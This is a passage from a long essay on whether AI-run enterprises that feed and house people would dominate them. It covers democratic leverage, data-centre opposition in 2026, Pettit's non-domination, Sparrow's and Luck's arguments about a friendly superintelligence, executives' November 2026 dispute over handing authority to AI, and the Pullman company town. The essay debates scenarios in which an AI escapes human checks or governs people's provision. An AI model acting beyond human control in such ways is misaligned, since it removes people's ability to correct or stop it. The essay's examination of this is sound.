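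The decline could also be too slow to notice. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain* describes a warning by the Oxford political economist Jean-Paul Carvalho about countries that rely on a handful of AI companies. His example is a 1% loss in the quality of a country's AI models that compounds over a decade and has no obvious culprit. If a provider let its provision slip by 1% a year, the 110 would fall to about 99 after ten years and 90 after twenty. Until then the recipients would still be at least as well off as workers with bargaining power and might see little reason to worry. After that they would fall below the floor that the workers still had.

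Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence. They accept that a state run largely by AI might look benevolent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. But they also point out that people have leverage over a government that depends on their taxes, and that this leverage can pass to the government if they come to depend on its payments.

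*The Intelligence Curse* concedes that abundance could keep people alive and materially comfortable despite a great deal of inequality and loss of power, and Drago and Laine call that outcome good. But they worry that an arrangement that leaves people without power may not stay good for long.

### Voters might still be in charge

People can withhold votes and spending as well as labour. Arbel and colleagues, whose proposal for AI-run corporations appeared earlier, answer the fear of disempowerment by saying that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Two of them, Goldstein and Salib, developed this reply in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). They argue that voters don't want to starve and that democracies respond to such pressure with taxes and transfers. If AI displaced most workers, most of the electorate would demand redistribution, not just a small, poor minority.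 People with money from transfers would also remain the economy's main customers, so firms would still have to make what people wanted.

They think this holds even in the extreme case where one private company owns all the AI labour. It would have a great deal of money but few votes, so the majority could regulate it heavily or take it over. Growth would suffer, but ordinary voters would get plenty of goods. The reasoning draws on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behaviour by how many supporters they need to stay in power. A dictator who needs a few generals can buy them houses, but a president who needs half the country can't afford to do that for everyone, and finds it cheaper to provide things they can all use, such as roads and schools.

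Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with rentier states, which get their money mainly from a resource rather than from taxing their people. They note that in the original theory, the income comes from abroad and the state owns the resource. A state that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on citizens, because the owners could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production.

This last point helps recipients less than it seems to, because the citizens who could shut down production are the ones who own the AI. Recipients who owned none of it would have nothing to shut down, and the state would have more reason to please the owners than the recipients. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership. That would solve the problem if it happened, but it would do so by giving recipients something to withhold, which puts Goldstein and Salib closer to Holmes on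 this point than the rest of their paper suggests.

The takeover example is stronger because voters need only vote, but officials must still carry out the result by entering the company's buildings, running its systems and keeping the kitchens open on the day ownership changes. If the company's own AI handles the police payroll and the town's food, voters may hesitate before the officials do. Kulveit and colleagues add that elections could continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI systems to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

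Holmes lists votes alongside labour and taxes as things that protect people only if somebody needs them. A politician needs votes as long as losing an election means leaving office. That depends on judges, soldiers and civil servants obeying the result, and at present they are all people. Votes seem to protect people if enough of these officials remain human, or if the machines that replace them reliably obey the law.

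### Conviction and the fear of revolt

Some concessions never depended on an economic need for those who benefit. Disability benefits go to people who may be unable to work, and laws against cruelty protect animals, which cannot vote or organise a strike. People passed these laws largely because they thought them right. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are very slow to change and that the ideas of the Enlightenment mattered, but they think material incentives outweigh them in the long run. Holmes also credits movements that made it dangerous to exclude people, and says only that dependence helped their victories last.

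Conviction is a promising basis for benevolent provision, because a provider with good values could in principle keep them for a very long time. But the animals are a discouraging example. The same countries that punish cruelty to a dog keep farm animals in conditions that few voters would accept for dogs. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in a fully automated economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which other beings feed and house without consulting them. (The farmer does need the cattle, which again suggests that need without the power to refuse is worth little.)

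Fear of revolt is different, because people whom nobody needs can still be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib explain it with a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich control taxes and the poor can revolt. When revolt looks likely to succeed, the rich would rather promise transfers than risk it. But the threat comes and goes, and the poor can foresee that the rich will break their promise once the threat has passed, so they have reason to revolt now. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because the median voter then sets the taxes and the rich can't easily take the vote back when the threat fades.

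Recipients face much the same problem with a generous provider as the one in this model. A promise to keep giving 110 means little if nothing can make the provider keep it later. Voting rights over the provider might do that, but the model also implies that the rich concede the vote while they are afraid. If recipients waited until the provider had nothing to fear from them, they would be asking for voting rights as a favour.

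It is unclear whether AI makes revolt easier or harder. *The Intelligence Curse* gives three objections to relying on revolt: the incentive to neglect people remains, a regime that buys off its population can return to repression, and AI surveillance and drones could make uprisings hopeless. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and that AI systems with their own goals might clash with the leaders who rely on them. Surveillance and drones seem more likely to favour a government, because it can afford more of both. And if AI soldiers refused to fire, the recipients would depend on the AI's choice for their safety, much as they depended on it before.

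### Land, water, electricity and permits

AI companies still need things that the public controls, and in 2026 Americans began to refuse them. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked about them in 2001. In April, half of data centre opponents gave resource use as a reason, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Supporters mostly hoped for jobs.

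Other pollsters find lower but rising opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) puts it at 61% in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March.

People have acted on these opinions. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). New York went further in July by suspending, for up to a year, permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more (Jackson and Bernard 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). On November 3, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. By Bonatesta's count (2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*), they approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. In the year up to mid-November, voters took the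 restrictive side in 46 of 47 measures (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

Holmes calls local permission one of the last forms of leverage that citizens have in an economy built on assets they don't own. But they have this leverage only as long as companies need their permission. Governments can take land by compulsory purchase, pass national laws that override local ones, or use emergency powers over the electricity grid. Holmes thinks communities that stand in the way have little reason to feel reassured by American history.

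So far state governments have mostly sided with the objectors. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) contrasts this with housing, where states have often overruled towns that refused to allow building. The article treats the opposition to data centres as a moral panic. Because a growing number of governors have restricted data centres, it favours a federal law that overrides local zoning, and cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent.

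The federal government has already found one way round local consent. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land, approved the first AI data centre on public land. Groetzinger (2026), in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, writes that the bureau did so by amending an existing right-of-way, without a public comment period or a new environmental review. Groetzinger works for an advocacy group that objects to the approval.

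Developers can also go to court. Texas counties that have tried to slow construction face legal challenges, according to *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026). In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters backed a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis, which already had permits for a 250-megawatt site there and says it has spent over $42 million on it, sued the city within days. Prologis claims a right to finish what the city had approved, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre over residents' objections because the developers had applied before the city tightened its rules.

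The experience of the two towns suggests that permission gives a community the most bargaining power before anything is built. A community grants permission once, whereas workers can threaten to stop work again and again. Water and electricity are closer to labour because a data centre needs them every day, but a community can threaten to cut them off only if it controls the supply. An enterprise that already owned the town's land, pipes and power station would not need to ask the town for anything.

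The comparison is also weak because a town that turns away a data centre gives up some tax revenue and a few jobs but keeps its AI services, which run from somewhere else. Recipients who blocked their own provider's water would cut off their own food, so unless they had another source, they would have more to lose than the provider.

### What would settle it

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like these. But they also praise Norway for looking after its people well. A budget can show that a state needs its people's work less, but not that they have lost their say in how it is run.

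Some of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose come closer. They would track AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation, and how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes. The dispute is about the last of these, which is hard to measure while governments and voters want the same thing.

The best evidence would come from places where people's work no longer mattered, they could still vote, and whoever controlled the machines wanted to give them less. If voters there regularly reversed the cuts, Goldstein and Salib would be right that the vote is enough. If the cuts lasted there, but voters who still had jobs reversed similar ones elsewhere, then voters' power would have depended on the need for their labour. Twenty years of generous provision would not support either side, because the provider gives 110 in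 both rows of the table.

Pensioners in democracies are perhaps the nearest existing case. Most have stopped working, but they vote in large numbers, and governments that try to cut their pensions often back down. This supports Goldstein and Salib. But pensioners live among people who still work and pay taxes, many of whom have parents on a pension and expect one themselves. No country has yet had nearly its whole population in the pensioners' position.

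## The view that a kind provider is still a master

Suppose a provider gives its recipients 110 a year for fifty years and never considers giving them less. Someone who cares only about good provision would have no objection. Someone who thinks people need something they can withhold would say the recipients had been lucky. On a third view, the recipients were unfree for all fifty years, because the provider could have cut them off at any time and they couldn't have stopped it.

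Philosophers call this view republicanism, after the Roman republic, not the American party. Roman law divided people into the free and the enslaved, and a slave with a kind master was still a slave. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to develop this idea into a modern theory of freedom.

### Freedom as non-domination

On the most familiar account, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free if nobody prevents them from doing what they want. Pettit objects that this makes a slave free whenever the master happens not to interfere. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as non-domination instead. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

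1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect some of the choices open to the other party.

A provider that could evict people has the capacity to interfere even if it never evicts anyone. Domination can be narrow. For example, a restaurant owner may have this power over what the waiters wear at work but not over whom they marry. Domination also comes in degrees, so it is usually more useful to ask how dominated people are than whether they are dominated at all.

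In Pettit's sense, an act is arbitrary if the agent can choose or reject it as they please, without having to take account of what the people affected think their interests are. It need not be random or capricious. A tax office interferes with people by taking their money, but the interference isn't arbitrary if an elected parliament sets the tax and people can challenge their bills in court. A landlord who overlooks late rent out of fondness for a tenant has arbitrary power, because only the fondness protects the tenant.

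Pettit later wrote of uncontrolled interference, meaning interference that the person affected does not control. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) retells his example of a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. The horse still wears a bridle, so it goes where it likes only as long as the rider doesn't mind. The rider's good intentions would not change this, and Pettit counts paternalism, where one person overrides another for that person's own good, as a clear case of domination. The provider that moved an old man out of his damp flat may have been right that the move would help his lungs, but if he had no effective way to contest it, the provider dominated him.

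Pettit offers the eyeball test for everyday use. People are free enough, even if they are unequal in wealth, when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference because they know that nobody has this kind of power over them. The test also limits how much protection people can demand, since nobody can be safe from every conceivable interference. But it relies on people's sense of their own position, so it is better at detecting powerlessness in a frightened population than in a contented one. People who have been well provided for over fifty years might happily look their provider's managers in the eye despite having no power.

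### Ely and Addams on Pullman

The economist Richard Ely found something like a frightened population in Pullman, the Illinois company town. His article *Pullman: A Social Study* appeared in Harper's magazine in 1885, nine years before the strike that made the town notorious. Ely admired much of what he saw, including the housing, the sanitation and the town's appearance, and thought most residents had as much material comfort as they could reasonably expect. Judged by material provision alone, Pullman would have been close to a success.

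Ely objected to the company's power and called the whole arrangement "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". The company owned all the land and every building, and could end a lease on ten days' notice. Residents believed that company spies were watching them, and they stopped talking freely once they learned that Ely meant to publish. Ely thought Bismarck had less power over Germany than the company had over the town. "Whether the power be exercised rightfully or wrongfully, it is there all the same," he wrote, making Pettit's main claim more than a century before Pettit did.

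Ely was a visitor, and residents may have distrusted him as a stranger taking notes without fearing their landlord. The company also intended the town to earn a return, so it wasn't fully benevolent. Still, Ely's complaint did not depend on bad treatment, and he made it while business was good.

*A Modern Lear*, an essay the social reformer Jane Addams wrote after the 1894 strike and published in 1912, compares Pullman's founder, George Pullman, to King Lear, who gives generously but cannot bear a daughter who won't be grateful on his terms. Addams accepted that Pullman had wanted to do good, but she thought he had played the benefactor for so long that he could no longer meet his workers in "frank equality". She believed that philanthropists do a great deal of harm when they try to do good to people rather than with them.

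Addams's criticism overlaps with Pettit's but isn't the same. A court that could overturn evictions would have met much of Pettit's objection, while Addams wanted the employer and the workers to decide together what sort of town to have. She admitted that progress by consent is slower, and she also blamed the workers for a vision of freedom that left out the employer. An AI-run provider could survey every resident every evening and act on the answers, so it might avoid Pullman's ignorance of what people wanted, but it would still choose the questions and own the town.

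### Interfering by stopping

Eviction is plainly interference, but it is less obvious that a provider interferes when it merely stops giving. If a friend who often buys me lunch decides not to, the friend hasn't interfered with my choices. A provider might likewise say that its food is a gift.

Pettit allows that an omission can sometimes be interference, as when a pharmacist refuses, for no good reason, to sell somebody a medicine they urgently need. Such a refusal counts as interference if it makes the person's choices worse than those they could otherwise count on. If a new provider left after a month, a town that still had its farms and shops would be roughly where it started. Twenty years later, with the farms under housing and the shops closed, the same decision would leave people hungry. The provider can therefore come to dominate its recipients without changing its behaviour, because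 their other sources of supply have disappeared.

As the earlier bargaining figures show, the degree of domination depends on what recipients could get elsewhere. Recipients who get 110 from the provider and could get 60 elsewhere lose 50 if it stops. If they could get only 20 elsewhere, they lose 90, and a threat to stop would put more pressure on them.

A provider that supplies many things also has power over many kinds of choice. It can make food and housing depend on anything it can observe, such as how tidy people keep their homes, which meetings they go to or what they write about the provider. It need not announce these conditions. A tenant who suspects that the provider records complaints will probably complain less, even if neither of them ever mentions it.

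| Arrangement | What a refusal to supply costs | Who can prevent or reverse it | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grocer among several | A longer walk | Nobody needs to | Almost none |
| Regulated water company | Serious hardship | A regulator and the courts | Slight |
| State pension | Most of some people's income | Voters and the courts | Slight while both have force |
| Pullman in 1885 | A home, often a job too | Nobody in the town | Heavy |
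| AI-run provider that answers to nobody | Home, food and care together | Nobody | Heavier still, however kind |

The technical design of a system can change these answers. A public drinking fountain serves whoever walks up to it, so its owner can turn it off but can't use it to punish one person. The same would be true of a canteen that fed everybody without identifying them. A canteen that recognised each face could tailor every meal to the diner's health, which a benevolent provider would surely want to do. But it could also refuse one diner, so some of what makes provision better also makes it more dominating.

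### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

Much work on AI safety aims to ensure that very powerful AI systems care about people. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would not solve the problem. He starts from a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if we're lucky computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow objects to being a pet even in a good home. His argument runs roughly as follows:

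1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nobody dominates them, and anyone who could interfere arbitrarily in their choices does dominate them.
3. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far cleverer than any human, could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted to.
4. Nobody could check it, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
5. Power that nobody can check is arbitrary, however kindly its holder uses it.
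6. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and they have strong reason not to create one.

Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want, listens to their discussions and then carries out their wishes, acting as the executive with humanity as the legislature. Sparrow agrees that AI can often serve people in this way. But a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only when it is, as Sparrow puts it, "hostage to reason". The government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who aren't persuaded have to be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might listen to everyone with endless patience, but people who rejected its reasons would have no way to stop it.

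The other possibility is an AI that will never turn against people. Sparrow argues that if such an AI merely never wants to harm people, they remain subject to its wishes, since it could harm them if those wishes changed. People would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against human interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and is unsure whether something so limited would be an agent at all. Succeeding would also be dangerous, because the AI would be locked into one idea of human interests, and nobody could correct it if that idea was wrong or people's interests changed.

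Sparrow also expects people to be uncomfortable living under an AI, however friendly it is. They would pander to it, as dogs and cats do to whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react. This prediction is weaker than his other claims, though his main argument doesn't depend on people being anxious. Plenty of people who depend on a reliable institution hardly think about it, and recipients who had never missed a meal might plan with great confidence.

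The argument assumes that nobody could check the AI, which is doubtful for the kind of AI-run enterprise that might appear soon. The AI that managed a café in Stockholm forgot its own bread orders, and its owners could have switched it off at any moment. Yet a provider does not need to be superintelligent to be beyond its recipients' control. An AI of quite ordinary ability would have the power that Sparrow fears if it owned the farms, the flats and the clinic, and no court or regulator could give it orders. Its domination would then come from what it owned and the lack of any outside authority. That would be easier to prevent, since people know how to write property law but not how to restrain a superintelligence.

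Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides so well that it becomes illogical for people to decide anything for themselves. The whole human race would then be under something like a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who can't. But conservators normally answer to a court that can remove them, and Pettit's followers would care a great deal about whether any similar body had authority over the AI.

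Krook assumes that no reward could compensate for losing autonomy. He cites the slaveholders' claim that their slaves were happy, and replies that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy. The republican case is stronger without this reply. If domination were wrong only because it made people miserable, a survey showing that recipients were happy would refute the objection. Sparrow can accept such a survey and still object. He even allows that people might sometimes have good reason to agree to become an AI's pets, but thinks they should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

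### Luck's reply

The philosopher Morgan Luck thinks a lot depends on Sparrow's argument. Most people board planes, even though a crash would kill them, because they are likely to arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that ended without deaths after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home without asking how likely a crash was. Similarly, if life under a friendly superintelligence is the best possible outcome and is itself bad, there is no point in estimating how likely the worse outcomes are.

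Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the friendly AI with God. The argument then becomes that people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them, and therefore should not want God to exist. Many people do want God to exist, including some who don't believe that God does. If they find this conclusion unacceptable, and God is like a friendly superintelligence in the relevant ways, they must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

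The comparison needs a fairly minimal conception of God, which Luck borrows from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. In this conception, God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. These attributes make God perfectly good, because God knows what is best and nothing irrational prevents God from doing it. God may never have intervened in the world, but must be able to.

Luck then checks whether any of Sparrow's reasons applies to the AI but not to God. Perfect goodness makes no difference, because people have no control over a perfectly good agent's interference either. God might consult humanity before sending a flood, but humanity could not depose him if it disliked his decision, and nobody can face God as an equal.

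Sparrow's doubt about whether a hard-wired AI would be an agent does not separate the two cases either. Luck points out that most readers are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents. A perfectly good God would be incapable of any immoral desire, yet theologians don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. So an AI that is unable to form unfriendly desires might still be an agent. This is Luck's most useful point for a provider, because it weakens one of Sparrow's objections to building an AI that cannot turn on people. It doesn't answer the practical objections that nobody knows how to build such an AI and that it might be stuck with a mistaken idea of people's interests.

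Since the parallel holds, Luck looks for the faulty premise and rejects the first, that people should want to be free. He describes two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humanity transform itself, the new technology makes people decadent, and they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity wipes out or subjugates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

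He concludes that people should want what he calls optimal freedom, rather than as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom leaves room for someone to dominate them for the right reasons. The right kind of dominator would leave people as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to step in when that was right. Before stepping in, it would weigh the harm it could prevent against the freedom lost by interfering. It should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

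Luck gives parenthood as an ordinary example of this. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably dominate their children, and that removing their power to do so would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Gheaus wants parents to dominate their children as little as good care allows. Luck notes that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, so the example shows only that some domination is acceptable, not that adults need a parent.

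He concludes that a friendly superintelligence might be very bad, but that if the AI were the right kind of agent, the loss of freedom would not be what made it bad. He isn't confident that the AI would be that kind of agent.

### How far the reply reaches

Some people would accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there is no God, and he suspected that a "cosmic authority problem" was fairly common. A more serious weakness in the parallel is that Swinburne's God is good by definition, so believers can want God to exist without the risk people take in accepting a provider that may not be good. People also choose whether to build the provider, which nobody does with God.

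The two futures are open to a different objection. In the better one, the AI prevents people from killing others. Republicans have never opposed preventing murder, but they want it done by a power that is answerable to somebody. Luck's story works because humanity as a whole has gone wrong and no answerable power is left. That may justify an AI that can prevent a massacre, but it doesn't justify one that can decide who gets which flat. A provider of food and housing would have that power every day, even with no atrocity to prevent.

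Parents' power is also limited in ways that a provider's might not be. Other adults can report them, courts can take their children away, and the children grow up and leave. Recipients of total provision would remain in the children's position for life unless the arrangement were designed to end.

An important part of Luck's reply still stands. Non-domination is one good among several, and Sparrow himself allows that people might sometimes be right to trade it away. In a famine, for example, if the only enterprise that could feed a region was one that nobody could control, it would be absurd to refuse the food in the name of freedom. Republicans can accept this and still insist that the region has given up something valuable, and that it should try to regain its freedom once people have eaten.

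### If capacity alone is enough

Other critics object to Pettit's definition. Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), argues that if the mere capacity to interfere makes people unfree, then nobody can be free. Among three neighbours of equal strength, any two could join forces and rob the third. They could hire a guard, but a guard stronger than any two of them could rob all three. In a larger society, some larger group could always overpower you if its members chose to cooperate, and that group could include the citizens and officials who are supposed to protect you.

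Republicans answer that a possible gang isn't yet an agent. Pettit's dominators are people or organised bodies that can decide to interfere, whereas the two neighbours would first have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out. Laws and settled habits make this harder, so people in a well-run society can have very little to fear from gangs that haven't formed. But republicans then seem to concede that freedom depends partly on what other people are disposed to do, and they need to explain why a provider's settled kindness shouldn't count too. They can say that habits shared by millions of people persist when one person changes their mind.

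That reply is of little help to anyone defending an AI-run provider. A human landlord who wants to clear a whole street needs locksmiths and probably police, who can refuse just as a dictator's soldiers can. In Simpson's terms, the landlord has to assemble a coalition. An enterprise in which AI systems control the locks, the deliveries and the accounts could clear the street with a single decision. AI therefore turns a partly hypothetical power into an actual one, so critics who think Pettit worries too much about hypothetical power have a weaker objection here.

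Niko Kolodny raises a related difficulty about the state in *Being under the Power of Others* (2019) and later work. If citizens need a strong state to protect them from one another, they are all under its power, and one vote among millions gives nobody real control over it. It is hard to see why sharing power so thinly should stop the state from being a master. Pettit answers that citizens share control equally and can contest particular decisions, so someone who loses a vote can regard it as tough luck rather than the will of a superior. If an elected board cut everyone's rations after a bad harvest, a recipient could be angry without having been put in anyone's power. This answer is weaker for permanent minorities, who lose every vote.

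Kolodny thinks the real objection is to standing below another person. This gives a different verdict on some AI-run enterprises. If the AI has a human owner, recipients are plainly beneath the owner. If there is no human behind it, there may be no person for them to be inferior to, and they might regard the AI much as farmers regard the weather, which can ruin them but is not a master. Unlike the weather, though, an AI might take account of what people write about it. If it chose whom to supply, and for what reasons, it would seem a good deal more like a landlord.

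Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend versions of negative liberty, also criticize the republican view. They argue that power over people matters to their freedom because it makes interference more likely, so the likelihood already captures what republicans care about. By this reasoning, a provider with a 1% annual chance of going bad would be a modest threat to freedom, and one with no chance of going bad would be no threat. Republicans answer with the example of a kind master, whose slave may face a lower risk of interference than many free people do but is nevertheless somebody's property. Carter and Kramer can still condemn slavery on other grounds. The disagreement would matter in practice only for a provider that everyone had excellent reason to trust, and nobody has built such a provider.

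### The argument among AI companies in November 2026

Until recently this was a dispute among philosophers. In October 2026 Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked a "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the driving force in society in a lecture at Harvard. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy" and pointed out that AI had cost far fewer jobs than believers in the consensus would once have predicted. But he accepted that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window." His essay version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), came out in November with a note that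 the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

Some people in the industry seem to hold the view he was attacking. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and expects a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God" to rule humanity permanently. The developer didn't want this, but preferred it to everyone dying. After only three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes.

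The quarrel became public on November 25, when Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI but stay in charge in many others, even if they decided worse. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had suggested that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", and that the criteria could derive from human values. This possibility is the closest the dispute comes to total provision, and Pettit would ask who could overrule the AI's judgment of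 what deserved a reward.

Rivals had already spoken out for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering people a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if it means "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Elon Musk was more resigned, and repeated an old prediction that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors".

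Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) quotes him calling it "a terrible idea" to let AI govern. He separated this from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought AI might save many lives, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop so that people could adapt to losing jobs. He also thought AI should not build its own successors without limits. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, adds that he thinks people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, and that no single party should decide these matters.

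He also accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, sided with him against the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

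The executives' stated positions are similar. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei and Altman both called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". She also reports that Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would not be worth having even if it made decisions faster. Sparrow says much the same about benevolent dictators. All these executives sell AI that does more and more work without supervision, and they have an interest in sounding as though people will stay in charge of it, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would build.

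An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. By Sparrow's standard, this training is worth having but isn't enough, because it affects what an AI wants to do but doesn't ensure that anybody could stop it. Other critics doubt that the public has had any say so far. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if asked.

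Amodei's line between governing and completing tasks would be hard to draw inside an AI-run provider. Cooking ten thousand dinners is a task, but deciding whose portions to cut when the harvest fails is governing. An AI that ran the kitchens from end to end would make smaller decisions of this kind all the time, such as which street gets the repair crew first or whether the school gets the last of the fruit. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within twenty years people will "just have no idea what is happening anymore". Recipients who couldn't tell that the provider had made a choice about the fruit wouldn't know there was anything to contest.

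## Whether people can strike against the company that houses them

In the spring of 1894, workers in Pullman, Illinois, had a clear grievance. The company that employed them had cut their pay by about a quarter but, as their landlord, kept charging the same rent. They went on strike on May 11. By the end of the summer they had lost, and many were hungry. The strike is unusually well documented because President Grover Cleveland appointed a commission to investigate it, and two of the company's leaders gave the commission long statements in their own defence.

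### The model town

Pullman's Palace Car Company built sleeping cars and ran them on about three-quarters of the country's railway mileage. In 1880 it bought 500 acres near Chicago and built a factory and a town on 300 of them. As Pullman and Wickes explain in *The Strike at Pullman*, the company wanted good houses to attract the best mechanics, and it expected clean, sober surroundings to improve the workers and their work. It aimed to earn 6% a year on the houses. It refused to sell land in the town because a single private owner could have opened a saloon. Workers who wanted to own a home could buy one just outside, and 563 of the 3,284 shop employees had done so by 1894.

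Europe already had towns of this kind. The National Park Service's *Planned Communities and Pullman* describes Saltaire in Yorkshire, where the mill owner Titus Salt gave his workers houses with running water, a park and an institute with a library. One critic accused Salt of using good wages and conditions to trap his workers, then starting to cut their wages. It is unclear whether Salt did this, but an employer who is also the landlord is well placed to do it.

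Pullman was a healthy place. *The Pullman Strike of 1894* (Hannon, 2010) reports a death rate of 7 to 15 per thousand between 1881 and 1895, when American cities averaged 22.5, though a factory town full of working-age adults would have had a lower death rate anyway. Children had a free kindergarten and eight years of schooling. In 1896, two years after the strike, a jury at a hygiene exhibition in Prague voted Pullman the most perfect town in the world.

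The company also paid a doctor to treat injured workers. He asked each patient for a written statement of how the accident had happened and urged them to accept whatever settlement the company offered. If a patient sued, the doctor usually testified for the company, so a worker who wanted to sue had to find another doctor. The United States Strike Commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company* found no sign that the doctor had abused his position, but called the system "admirably conceived" for keeping the company out of court.

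The company collected rent from the shops but told the commission that it had never had any interest in their business, and other evidence supports this. The Pullman Museum's *The Arcade* says that John Hopkins, a timekeeper at the works, and a partner ran a firm in four rented shops from 1886. Hopkins fell out with George Pullman, partly over a promised rent rebate, moved the business to neighbouring Kensington and sued. A University of Sydney account says that the town had a market with rented space and no company store. Popular accounts, however, often say that the company ran the shops. WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, quotes an interviewee who says that Pullman grew the food people bought and that everything in the shopping arcade "went into the profit".

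The company was the shopkeepers' landlord, which gave it some power over them, but it didn't set the price of bread. It paid workers by cheque, and residents could spend their wages in the next town. By 1894 Hopkins was mayor of Chicago and among those asking the company to compromise, which he could hardly have done as its tenant.

The arrangement worked until June 1893. By the commission's account, wages were generally ample and nobody complained about the rents. That July, 2,425 of the company's employees had savings of about $240 each in the town's bank, nearly five months' pay at the average wage. Even the refusal to sell land caused no trouble while there was plenty of work.

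### Lower wages and the same rent

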